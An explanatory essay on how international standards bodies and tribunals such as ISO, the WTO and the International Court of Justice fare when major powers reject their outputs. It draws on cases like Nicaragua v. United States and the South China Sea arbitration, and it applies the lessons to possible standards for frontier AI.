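# What happens to international AI standards bodies when major powers reject their decisions

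## Standards, rulings and the bodies that issue them

International standards bodies write common technical rules for things that cross borders, such as food labels, radio equipment, company accounts and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly any can force anyone to comply, so they depend on governments and companies choosing to use their rules. That choice matters most when a major power makes it. A major power here means a state, or the European Union (EU), whose refusal changes what everyone else gains from the rule. After past refusals, some bodies stopped working, some lost part of their field to a rival standard, and some carried on much as before. Governments and AI companies now face the same problem with rules for the most powerful AI systems.

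The word "output" covers anything such a body issues for others to follow, whether a standard, a test method, a ruling or a report.

### Standards and rulings

A standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition in the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also requires consensus among those who wrote the document and approval by a recognised body. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty among the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a standard is voluntary, and a mandatory document is called a "technical regulation". The same text can be a standard for the body that wrote it and a technical regulation in a country that has put it into law.

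A ruling settles a dispute between named parties. A tribunal applies existing rules to the facts and decides whether a party has broken its obligations.

A trade dispute over tinned fish involved both a standard and a ruling. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Its declared purpose, according to *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines*, a legal commentary on the case, was to keep European shoppers from confusion. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. The standard was Codex Stan 94, from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, and it listed the Peruvian fish among those that traders could sell as sardines. It was addressed to canners and food ministries worldwide but did not bind any of them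 on its own.

Peru complained to the WTO in March 2001, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing tribunal for appeals, ruled in September 2002 in *European Communities* (2002). The Europeans had argued that only a few countries had approved Codex Stan 94 and that it was under review. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reports that they lost because the trade agreement required them to follow the international standard and they had not.

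According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the judges also agreed with the lower panel that a document can count as a standard in trade law even if the body approved it without consensus. Other countries can therefore still cite an international standard in a trade case against a government that voted against it.

### Three kinds of body

Treaty organisations have states as members. Governments create them by agreement, fund them and send officials to their meetings. Examples include the WTO and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. The category has a loose boundary, and *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, also counts treaty secretariats with narrow mandates and informal clubs such as the G7 as international institutions. Some bodies of states issue only reports. The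 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, assesses the science and deliberately prescribes no policy.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), by contrast, is non-governmental and its standards are not mandatory, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* points out. Its members, like those of the IEC, are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, as in China, and others are private associations, as in the United States, so "private or mixed" describes ISO better than "private". Experts, many of them company employees, write the drafts. A government that dislikes an ISO draft has to work through its national body, and how easy that is depends on how close the two are.

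Tribunals are the remaining kind of body. They can rule only when someone brings them a case, and they depend on others to appoint their members. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal. It has had fewer than three since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC publish their procedures in unusual detail. The 2026 version of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, is the first to apply one set of rules to both organisations. In the table, "participating members" are national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in the relevant committee.

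| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, a committee or another entitled proposer suggests a new standard, and participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, plus a promise of experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | Consensus in the group |
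| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | Nothing further |

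Suppose 40 national bodies vote on a final draft and 30 of them are participating members. The draft passes if at least 20 of those 30 vote for it and no more than ten of the 40 vote against it. The United States and China each have one vote. European countries vote through their own national bodies, so if they act together they come much closer to a blocking minority than the United States or China does alone.

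A national body that votes no at the enquiry or approval stage must give technical reasons, or its vote is not counted. Political disapproval alone therefore does not affect the tally, although a determined objector can usually find a technical reason. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with a single extension of up to a year. For urgent needs, the committees can publish lighter documents called Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications. The rules allow competing versions of these on the same subject, so a disagreement can end in two documents from the same organization.

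In a WTO dispute, the governments involved first try to settle. If they fail, a panel, normally of three people, hears the case and writes a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to three members of the Appellate Body. The membership then adopts the appeal report unless every member, including the winner, agrees not to, so the loser cannot block the ruling.

### What consensus means

Both ISO and the WTO claim to work by consensus, which in each case means roughly that nobody keeps up an objection. It doesn't require everyone to say yes. The two organisations differ over whose objection counts and what it can stop.

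ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, reached by a process that tries to take all views into account, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the Directives state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. If the leaders cannot resolve the objection, they may record it in the minutes and continue, and the objector may appeal. Once a draft goes to a formal ballot, the sustained opposition test no longer applies and only the votes count.

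A WTO decision has consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so silence and absence both count as assent. A formal objection by any member, for any reason, stops the decision. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, describes this as a veto held by each of the 166 members. A former chair of the Appellate Body, he recalls that governments expected one another to use it only where a vital national interest was at stake. They have not kept to that. In 2024, 126 members asked to add to the WTO's rulebook an investment agreement that would bind only them, and India refused.

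The WTO's founding treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) describes the voting rule and members' proposals for change. Many small and poor countries defend the veto as their one protection against larger ones, and their African, Caribbean and Pacific groups have called consensus non-negotiable. Van den Bossche himself offers the practical argument on their side that a minority is unlikely to comply with a majority decision against its vital interests.

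That argument also applies to ISO, where an outvoted country cannot prevent a standard's publication but remains free to ignore it in the market. Majority voting therefore protects ISO's ability to produce standards but does much less to ensure that they are used.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

National law is the most direct way to make an international standard binding. ISO and IEC members may adopt the standard as a national one, but it stays voluntary until a legislature or regulator copies the text into a regulation, or cites it by number and requires people to follow it. A milder approach, common in EU product law, is to set a general duty and presume that a manufacturer who follows the cited standard has met it. The manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that it works equally well.

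Governments can also easily favour or drop a standard through procurement. A ministry that writes a standard into a tender excludes every supplier that does not meet it, without needing a parliamentary vote. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* leaves government purchasing specifications to a separate procurement agreement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it.

Private contracts can also make standards enforceable. If a hospital's contract for scanners requires a given safety standard and the supplier ignores it, the hospital can sue, and the court will enforce the contract regardless of who wrote the standard. An insurer can refuse to cover firms that do not comply, or charge them more. This pressure crosses borders readily, since a firm whose government rejects the standard may still have customers and insurers who insist on it.

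Trade agreements are the remaining route, and the one used against the European sardine rule. When a WTO member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 of the agreement requires the member to use the standard as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the international standard and serves one of the agreement's listed aims, such as safety or national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complainant has to show otherwise.

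This duty is weaker than it sounds, particularly for AI. It applies only to governments that regulate, so a government that prefers to have no rule does not breach it. The agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, which excludes a body open only to like-minded states. The agreement also covers goods but not services. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, so much of what an AI standard would govern may fall outside the agreement. A government that loses before a panel can also appeal to a tribunal that now has no members, so the appeal cannot be heard.

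### Frontier AI, and what a standard for it could contain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system that does one job, such as reading X-rays. A model stops being frontier AI when newer models overtake it.

A standard for such models could contain a test method that fixes the tasks, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and the scoring, so that a laboratory in London and one in Beijing would get comparable results from the same model. It could also set a capability threshold, a level of performance at which further duties begin, such as giving an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. An incident report format would require a developer to record which system was involved when something went wrong, what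 happened, how bad it was and what the developer did next. *International AI Institutions* describes a 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would, among other tasks, keep a worldwide incident database in one standard form. The most demanding content would be a required safeguard, such as protecting the model's files against theft or blocking certain requests, because it can be expensive, cause delays and drive away customers, while a shared report form only adds some paperwork.

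AI is harder to standardise than a fish label because the science is less settled and the technology changes quickly. According to Electropedia, standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, but there is little consolidated science for frontier AI. The same literature review cites a warning by Roberts that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, whereas researchers still disagree about some basic risks of AI. A project that uses the full 36 months that ISO and the IEC allow could easily begin with one generation of models and finish with another. Lighter documents would come out faster, but with less agreement behind them.

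Suppose a body overcomes these difficulties and publishes a test method and a threshold, but the government of the country where the leading developers work rejects both. The committee can still meet, and other countries may still cite the standard in their laws, tenders and contracts. It is harder to say what the body has lost, because it could never compel that government to comply.

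## What it means for an international body to have authority, and to lose it

An international body has authority to the degree that the governments, firms and others it addresses treat its outputs as reasons to act, whether or not anyone can force them to. A body that cannot compel anyone can therefore still lose its authority. A manufacturer is responding to authority when it redesigns a plug because the relevant standard has changed, but not when its engineers had already settled on the new design for their own reasons.

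Courts are the best-studied case. *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts* (Alter, Helfer and Madsen, 2016) describes legal authority in similar terms. People comply because a court has said what the law requires, not because the order suits them. Motives for following standards are usually more mixed, since a firm often follows one mainly because its customers and suppliers do. The standard still has authority, because the firm would behave differently without it.

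### Legal power, legitimacy, compliance and survival

A body has legal power when a treaty or statute gives it the right to decide. The East African Court of Justice, for example, has the power to rule on breaches of its region's trade rules. Alter and colleagues report that businesses told the legal scholar James Gathii such breaches were widespread. But the businesses saw the court as unhelpful and relied on other channels, such as political contacts, so the court has legal power but no authority among them. ISO, by contrast, has no legal power over any company, so whatever authority it has comes from the use of its standards.

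A body is legitimate if it deserves to be followed or, in the sociological sense, if people believe it does. A government may follow a ruling it thinks wrong, as the United States did for a time in the Avena case. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ordered a review of the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the United States had violated their right to consular help. The US government disputed the court's reading of the treaty and withdrew its consent to future cases under that treaty. Even so, President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the ruling.

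The same case shows that an international body's ruling can have authority even when a country doesn't fully comply with it. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held the president's directive unconstitutional, so the 51 did not get an automatic review. A few state courts and officials still relied on the international ruling to grant reviews and to commute at least one death sentence. Compliance can also occur without any authority, as when a country's existing law happens to match a new standard.

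A body can also survive without authority. The International Conference for Promoting the Technical Unification of the Railways, which dated from 1882, worked to make rolling stock uniform enough to cross Europe's borders. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) recounts that it formally survived the First World War and gained members. But a fight between Germany and France for control of it left it practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

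### Whose recognition counts

Alter and colleagues measure a court's authority by what people say and do, regardless of their reasons. In their account, a court has authority over an audience that recognises its rulings as binding and takes meaningful steps towards carrying them out. A government that praises a ruling but does nothing falls short, as does one whose conduct happens to match a ruling it does not recognise as binding. The level of a court's authority depends on which audiences meet both conditions.

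Both requirements need adjusting for a standards body. A voluntary standard creates no obligation, so the equivalent of recognition is using it as a benchmark, as when a regulator cites it, a buyer writes it into a tender, or a laboratory reports its results against it. A standard also has no losing party. The closest equivalent to the parties in a case is the national bodies and firms that drafted and approved the standard, but their response is weaker evidence because most of them already agreed with it. The last column of the table shows these adjustments.

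| Level of authority | Who responds to a court | Example | Who would respond to a standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | The East African Court of Justice on trade rules | Nobody |
| Narrow | Only the parties to a case | The Caribbean Court of Justice in its early cases on regional law | Only the members that wrote and approved the standard |
| Intermediate | Likely future parties, and officials who apply the law | Colombian officials anticipating the Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Firms, regulators and buyers that had no part in drafting |
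| Extensive | Industries, lawyers, scholars and campaigners as well | The Andean Tribunal of Justice on intellectual property | Testing laboratories, insurers, courts and universities as well |
| Popular | The general public | No international court so far | Shoppers who look for a conformity mark |

A court can influence other governments even when the government it ruled against refuses to comply. The United Kingdom publicly refused to follow a European Court of Human Rights judgment on prisoners' voting rights, but Ireland changed its own law in response to the same judgment. In that dispute, the court had no narrow authority, which covers the parties to a case, but it had some intermediate authority, which extends to governments in a similar position. Ireland, however, was bound by the same convention and could have faced a similar case. A country that drops a voluntary standard after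 a major power has done so often faces no comparable legal threat. The Irish example shows that other governments may comply after one refuses, but not how often this happens.

Authority also varies within a single body. Alter and colleagues find that the Andean Tribunal has extensive authority over intellectual property and, at best, narrow authority over the rest of its work. They find that the Inter-American Court has all three main levels of authority in Colombia and little or no authority in Venezuela. Saying that a body has lost its authority is therefore incomplete without saying with whom and over which issues.

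On this account, courts that deal with technical matters tend to gain authority more easily because few people outside the specialism have a reason to challenge them. But specialists often have other ways to settle their disputes, and a court that receives no cases cannot build authority. Standards bodies face similar pressures. Few ministers care how tinned fish is named, but a standard that decided whether a company could release its best AI model would quickly get their attention. Firms that disliked the standard could also take their work to a rival forum.

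*International Courts' de facto Authority and its Justification* (2018), a chapter in a book on the same framework, objects that the two-part test mainly suits the parties to a case. It argues that courts exercise authority over everyone else chiefly by setting reference points that other lawyers can hardly avoid, which it calls semantic authority. The objection fits standards bodies well. In the sardine dispute, Europe's lawyers rejected Codex Stan 94 but still had to argue about it. However, semantic authority is harder to measure than a change in the law, and a standard that nobody follows has lost most of its practical value, even if everyone discusses it.

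### Working, paralysed, inactive and dissolved

Authority comes in degrees, but the condition of the body falls into four rough classes. These include working bodies, which perform their main function, and paralysed bodies, which exist in law but cannot perform it, such as the WTO's Appellate Body.

An inactive body still formally exists and could do its work, but its members have stopped using it. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, stopped convening in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) describes a failed attempt to revive it in 2001, when Algerian officials held a summit and Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The members did not meet in full until 2012.

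A dissolved body no longer exists in law, because its members closed it, its treaty expired, or another body absorbed or replaced it. Its work may still continue, as when several functions of the League of Nations passed to the United Nations in 1946.

The practical difference between a paralysed body and an inactive one is that people still want the paralysed body's services, so it could resume work once someone removed the obstacle. An inactive body would also have to win back its users. A long paralysis can turn into inactivity as users make other arrangements.

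### How many organisations are "zombies"

Gray examined how many international organisations make progress on the job their members gave them, using a sample of 70 economic organisations from 1948 to 2013. All had a secretariat and were committed to at least a free-trade area. They included the European Union and many regional groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Gray classified each organisation as alive, zombie or dead in each year. The *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a reference work, showed whether it was active and held meetings. A gravity model predicted how much two member countries should trade, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. An organisation was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it remained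 active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the *Yearbook* omitted it or listed it as inactive.

About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares cover all the years together, so one organisation could appear in different groups at different times. The Mano River Union in West Africa, for example, moved from dead to zombie in 1992, when it began to meet more often, although its members still traded little. Gray's "dead" category therefore includes bodies that were inactive but still existed in law.

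Gray attributed the differences to the quality and freedom of the staff. Gray measured freedom on a scale of how far the secretariat could act independently in practice. Gray had no direct measure of quality, so used the attractiveness of the headquarters city instead, based on the hardship supplement the US State Department pays its own employees. In 2007 the supplement was 20% in Lusaka, home of one African trade organisation, and zero in Gaborone, home of another with largely the same members.

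Organisations with more independent secretariats were less likely to be zombies or dead. Zombies were also less common among organisations with richer members, and more common among those based in cities that were harder to live in. The number of competing organisations in the region had no clear effect, although Gray had expected rivals to draw away staff and resources.

These are associations, and the causes could run the other way. Governments that want an organisation to succeed may give it both autonomy and a headquarters in a pleasant city. Gray allowed for this by including a measure of how similarly members voted at the United Nations, but that is only a rough guide to how much they cared about a particular trade body. Judging organisations by trade can also overlook useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but turned to security and built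 what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

No gravity model exists for standards, so this method does not directly apply to a body such as ISO. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. That comparison is easier for a standards body, whose committees keep long records of meetings, drafts and votes.

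### Which organisations died

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni covered a much longer period and asked the simpler question of which organisations had ceased to exist. The dataset covers 561 intergovernmental organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and records what had happened to each by 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

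By 2015, 218 of the organisations, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58 outright, and 40 merged with or were absorbed by another organisation. Another 48 had fallen out of use, which the study defined as more than ten years without visible activity. Only four ended because their treaties expired. The 218 lasted an average of 23 years, and about half ended within two decades of their founding.

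Gray therefore classifies a body that meets every year but achieves nothing as a zombie, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts it as a survivor, and neither scheme has a category for paralysis.

Larger organisations survived better. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, each additional member state was associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of death, although size may partly be a result of success, since successful bodies attract members. The risk fell with age and levelled off at around 50 years. Technical and scientific organisations had a roughly 40% lower risk than economic ones. When they did end, they were more often succeeded by another body or merged, so some of the cooperation continued under another name.

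Global organisations were also less likely to have died than regional ones (28% against 41%). The model gives a far larger gap, with European regional bodies about seven times as likely to die as global ones. But nearly all regional bodies also restrict their membership, and the model gives restricted membership a strong protective effect that offsets much of the regional penalty. Because the two traits overlap so closely, the raw percentages are a safer guide.

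The First World War was a small test of how international organisations cope with a political rupture. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 ceased to exist during the war or its aftermath. Only two of the 19 technical organisations did so, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both security organisations. The survivors had 14 members on average, twice as many as the others. They included the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, whose work had great practical value but little geopolitical consequence.

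Extending that result to frontier AI would be rash. A test method for AI models is worded technically, but governments may see its consequences as strategic, as they did with the railways in 1914. The deadlocked railway conference was one of the technical-looking bodies counted as surviving the war.

### What neither study can show about a rejection

Neither study has data on whether a major power had rejected an organisation's outputs, so neither can show the effect of such a rejection. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar bodies whose outputs were and were not rejected, and checking how the bodies were doing beforehand, since a major power may be more willing to reject a body that is already weak. Departures are a separate matter, which Borzyskowski and Vabulas examine directly in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*

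The samples also leave out many of the bodies at issue. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded organisations whose main members are not states, which rules out ISO and the IEC. The dataset also omits bodies that other international organisations created, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission and the IPCC. A tribunal inside a larger organisation has no entry of its own, so it could stop working while its parent still counted as surviving.

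Death is an especially poor measure of damage to major international organisations because it is so rare. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identifies only 21 cases since 1815. Such an organisation could lose most of its users when a major power rejects its decisions and still survive.

### A short test

Four questions, asked before and after a rejection, give a better picture than whether the body still exists.

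1. Who cites its outputs? Citations in laws, tenders, contracts and judgments count, especially when they come from people who had no hand in the drafting.

2. Who changes their conduct because of them? A firm that redesigns a product after a standard appears is good evidence. A firm that announces it was already compliant is not.

3. Do people still bring it new work? Old standards can stay in contracts for years after a body has lost its users, so a fall in new cases, proposals or volunteer experts is usually an earlier warning than a fall in citations.

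4. Does the objector itself still use it? Official hostility and daily practice can differ. After the United States withdrew its consent to further cases like Avena, the State Department went on instructing federal, state and local police on how to meet the consular treaty's requirements.

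## The ways a major power can reject an output

A major power that dislikes an output can disregard it or act against the body that produced it. The table lists seven forms of rejection, starting with the one that usually does the body the least damage.

| Form of rejection | What it costs the objector | What it takes from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring one output | Complaints and sometimes retaliation | The effect of that output on the objector |
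| Denying the body's jurisdiction | The chance to argue its case or choose adjudicators | Future cases against the objector, and a hearing with both sides present |
| Refusing to sign | A vote in the treaty's later meetings | Coverage of the objector's territory and market |
| Withholding money | Goodwill, and its vote if the debt grows large enough | Staff, meetings and translations |
| Leaving | Its vote, its posts and some of its reputation for keeping commitments | Money, experts and coverage together |
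| Blocking staff or mandates | Little, since it keeps its seat and its vote | The ability to work for anyone |
| Founding a rival | Money, staff and years of persuading others to join | Its users, if they follow |

In the mildest form of rejection, a major power ignores an output but doesn't interfere with the rest of the body's work. The United States widely flouted WTO rules under both President Biden and President Trump, as the Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* points out. Countries that lose sales can respond with their own tariffs, but the rules still apply between all the other members.

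A power that denies a body's jurisdiction rejects its future rulings as well as its current ones. A power can also stay out of a whole agreement by refusing to sign it, or to ratify it after signing. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998, but according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the Senate opposed it and the next president rejected it. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

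A government that withholds money keeps its seat, and at the United Nations it loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two years' dues. A government that leaves gives up its vote at once and often comes to regret losing it. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), it returned in 2023 partly to keep China from gaining influence over global standards there in its absence.

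A major power can do more harm by staying in a body and blocking its work than by leaving, because a member that leaves gives up its veto. The United States, for example, stopped the WTO's Appellate Body from working for every member by refusing to fill seats on it. Governments can also put pressure on individual staff. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, mentions restrictions on digital services that affected a judge of the International Criminal Court.

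A rival body is expensive and works only if others join it. Between 1949 and 1952, several Eastern European countries left global bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and formed regional organisations, but the WHO outlived the Soviet bloc. China's new AI organisation also has to attract members and users. If a rival succeeds, it does longer-lasting damage than a blockage, because people still wait for a blocked body to resume work.

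### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the Central Intelligence Agency organised the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. It could do so because the United States had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, agreeing in advance to answer suits from any state that had done the same.

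Expecting the case, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the United Nations three days before Nicaragua filed it that the US acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But the 1946 declaration accepting that jurisdiction required six months' notice, and in November 1984 the judges held the United States to it. The United States also had a reasonable argument that Nicaragua had never properly completed its own acceptance. Five of the 16 judges voted against compulsory jurisdiction as a basis for the case, but 15 of the 16 agreed that the court could hear it on some ground, such as a 1956 treaty between the two countries.

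In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. That October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction altogether. The case continued because the court's statute allows it to proceed without one of the parties, and because its jurisdiction depends on whether it had jurisdiction on the day the case began.

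On 27 June 1986, the judges found by 12 votes to three that the United States had broken the customary rules against using force and intervening in another state's affairs. They ordered it to stop and to pay reparations. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua asked twice in 1986. Each time, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, made the same call by 94 votes to three, but it could not force the United States to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government that wanted better relations with Washington dropped the case, and Nicaragua never collected reparations.

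The United States did not comply with the Nicaragua ruling, but other governments kept bringing cases to the International Court of Justice. In the 1970s the court usually had one or two cases pending at a time, and by the early 1990s it had around ten. Fewer than 50 states accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, and more than 70 do now. The United States sued Italy there in February 1987, over an American company's factory in Sicily, and lost. The judges also relied on the Nicaragua ruling in later disputes, including Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, to decide how far a state is responsible for armed groups it supports.

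The end of the Cold War probably explains part of that growth. Some developing countries may also have trusted the court more after it ruled against a superpower. But the United States has never renewed its general consent, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that now accepts compulsory jurisdiction.

The American rejection had little effect on the other things the court depends on, its funding and its judges. Its budget is part of the general UN budget, and permanent members have no veto when the Security Council and the General Assembly elect its judges. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented in 1986 and stayed on the court until 2000.

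### The South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines began its case against China in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had ratified. Members of the convention accept compulsory settlement of most disputes about it, but they may exclude some subjects, and in 2006 China excluded disputes over sea boundaries. The Philippines therefore asked whether China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea was compatible with the convention, and how much sea the rocks and reefs there could give their owners. It did not ask who owned any island or where a boundary ran.

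China refused to take part. In a December 2014 position paper, it argued that the case was really about sovereignty over the islands, which the convention does not govern, and that the two countries had agreed to negotiate. The arbitrators treated the paper as a formal objection. In October 2015 they accepted jurisdiction over seven of the 15 Philippine claims and put off deciding on the rest.

China also appointed no arbitrator and paid nothing towards the costs. Either refusal could have stopped a tribunal with weaker rules. Under the convention, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court, fills any seats that a party leaves empty. The Philippines paid both its own share of the costs and China's.

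The award of 12 July 2016 went almost entirely against China. The five arbitrators found no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line" it draws around most of the South China Sea. They also found that nothing in the Spratly Islands was large or habitable enough to entitle a state to an exclusive economic zone, the band of up to 200 nautical miles in which a state controls fishing and drilling. China called the award null and void. Its coast guard has since repeatedly driven Filipino boats away from Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had upheld traditional fishing rights.

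Other governments were slow to invoke the award. Indonesia cited it in a note to the United Nations in May 2020, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so jointly that September. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, aligned its position on China's claims with the award in July 2020. India joined the Philippines in calling for compliance in 2023. Most of these governments had their own reasons to oppose China's claims and lost little by citing the award, so the citations are weak evidence that the award changed anyone's conduct.

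Judges' use of the South China Sea award is better evidence, because they cited it on questions unrelated to the nine-dash line. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea drew on the award in its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change to explain what states must do to protect the sea. China submitted arguments in those proceedings, and a Chinese judge sits on the tribunal.

The arbitration panel heard no later cases because it existed only for the one dispute, but the procedure stayed in use. Ukraine brought a case against Russia under it in September 2016, two months after the panel issued its award. Russia took part, although it had refused to appear in an earlier case over a Greenpeace ship it had seized.

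### How often states leave, and why

Neither objector left the organisation whose court it defied. Withdrawals are uncommon. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and organisations' records and found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. The rate has not risen in recent years, although the number of organisations has grown. Like Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, they counted only formal organisations of states, which excludes ISO.

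A country is more likely to withdraw when its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members, which leaves it less satisfied and less able to win changes from inside. It is also more likely to withdraw when its power has declined relative to other states. The proposed explanation is that a declining country has more bargaining leverage now than it expects to have later, while a rising one can wait. By that logic, China has more reason to stay and bargain than to leave.

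They found that none of nationalism, populism or strict enforcement reliably predicts withdrawal. Research on strict enforcement is divided. An earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), cites one study that found more withdrawals from organisations with more authority and another that found no relationship.

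Governments threaten to leave international bodies far more often than they leave, and by some calculations they carry out only about 10% of their threats. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It negotiated lower costs for itself, particularly in relation to China, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. About half of the countries that leave later return, though the 2024 article, which used somewhat different data, put the share at 40%.

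That article also tested whether withdrawals make organisations more likely to die. It followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. Withdrawals in general made no clear difference, but the departure of a founding member raised the risk of death in the following year to roughly five times its usual level. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 1.4 times to nearly 20 times.

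The most surprising result is that the departure of one of an organisation's largest economies is associated with the organisation's survival. The paper suggests that the remaining members may unite or carry out reforms, or that the powerful state may return. The estimate is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data died in the year after such a departure. It is therefore safer to read the result as showing no quick collapse than as showing a benefit. The category is also broad, because it includes any of the top three economies in even a small organisation.

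A powerful state's withdrawal can also lead other states to leave, though most withdrawals have no such effect. The United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been following Britain, or may simply have shared its complaints.

### The 66 organisations that the United States decided to leave

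On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The Federal Register published the full list in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The table groups the main bodies by subject.

| Subject | Bodies on the list |
|---|---|
| Climate, energy and nature | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, IPCC, International Renewable Energy Agency, International Solar Alliance, International Union for Conservation of Nature |
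| Trade, development and commodities | UN Conference on Trade and Development, International Trade Centre, four UN regional commissions, and groups for cotton, tropical timber, and lead and zinc |
| Law and democracy | International Law Commission, Venice Commission, International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance |
| Population, women and children | UN Population Fund, UN Women, UN offices on children and sexual violence in war |
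| Security and the internet | Global Counterterrorism Forum, Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, Freedom Online Coalition |
| Research and administration | UN University, UN System Staff College, UN System Chief Executives Board |

The list is less sweeping than its length suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of the 66 listed bodies among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, coalitions or funds. Some of the UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so no country can withdraw from them. For UN bodies, the order therefore defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

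The list of 66 international organizations that the United States will leave includes none of the main technical standards bodies, such as ISO, the IEC, the International Telecommunication Union and the Codex Alimentarius Commission. It also omits the WTO and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts negotiations on vehicle safety rules, although it includes the UN's other four regional commissions. *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reports that US officials wanted more influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and that they named the telecoms, shipping and labour agencies. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* found a similar pattern in internet policy.

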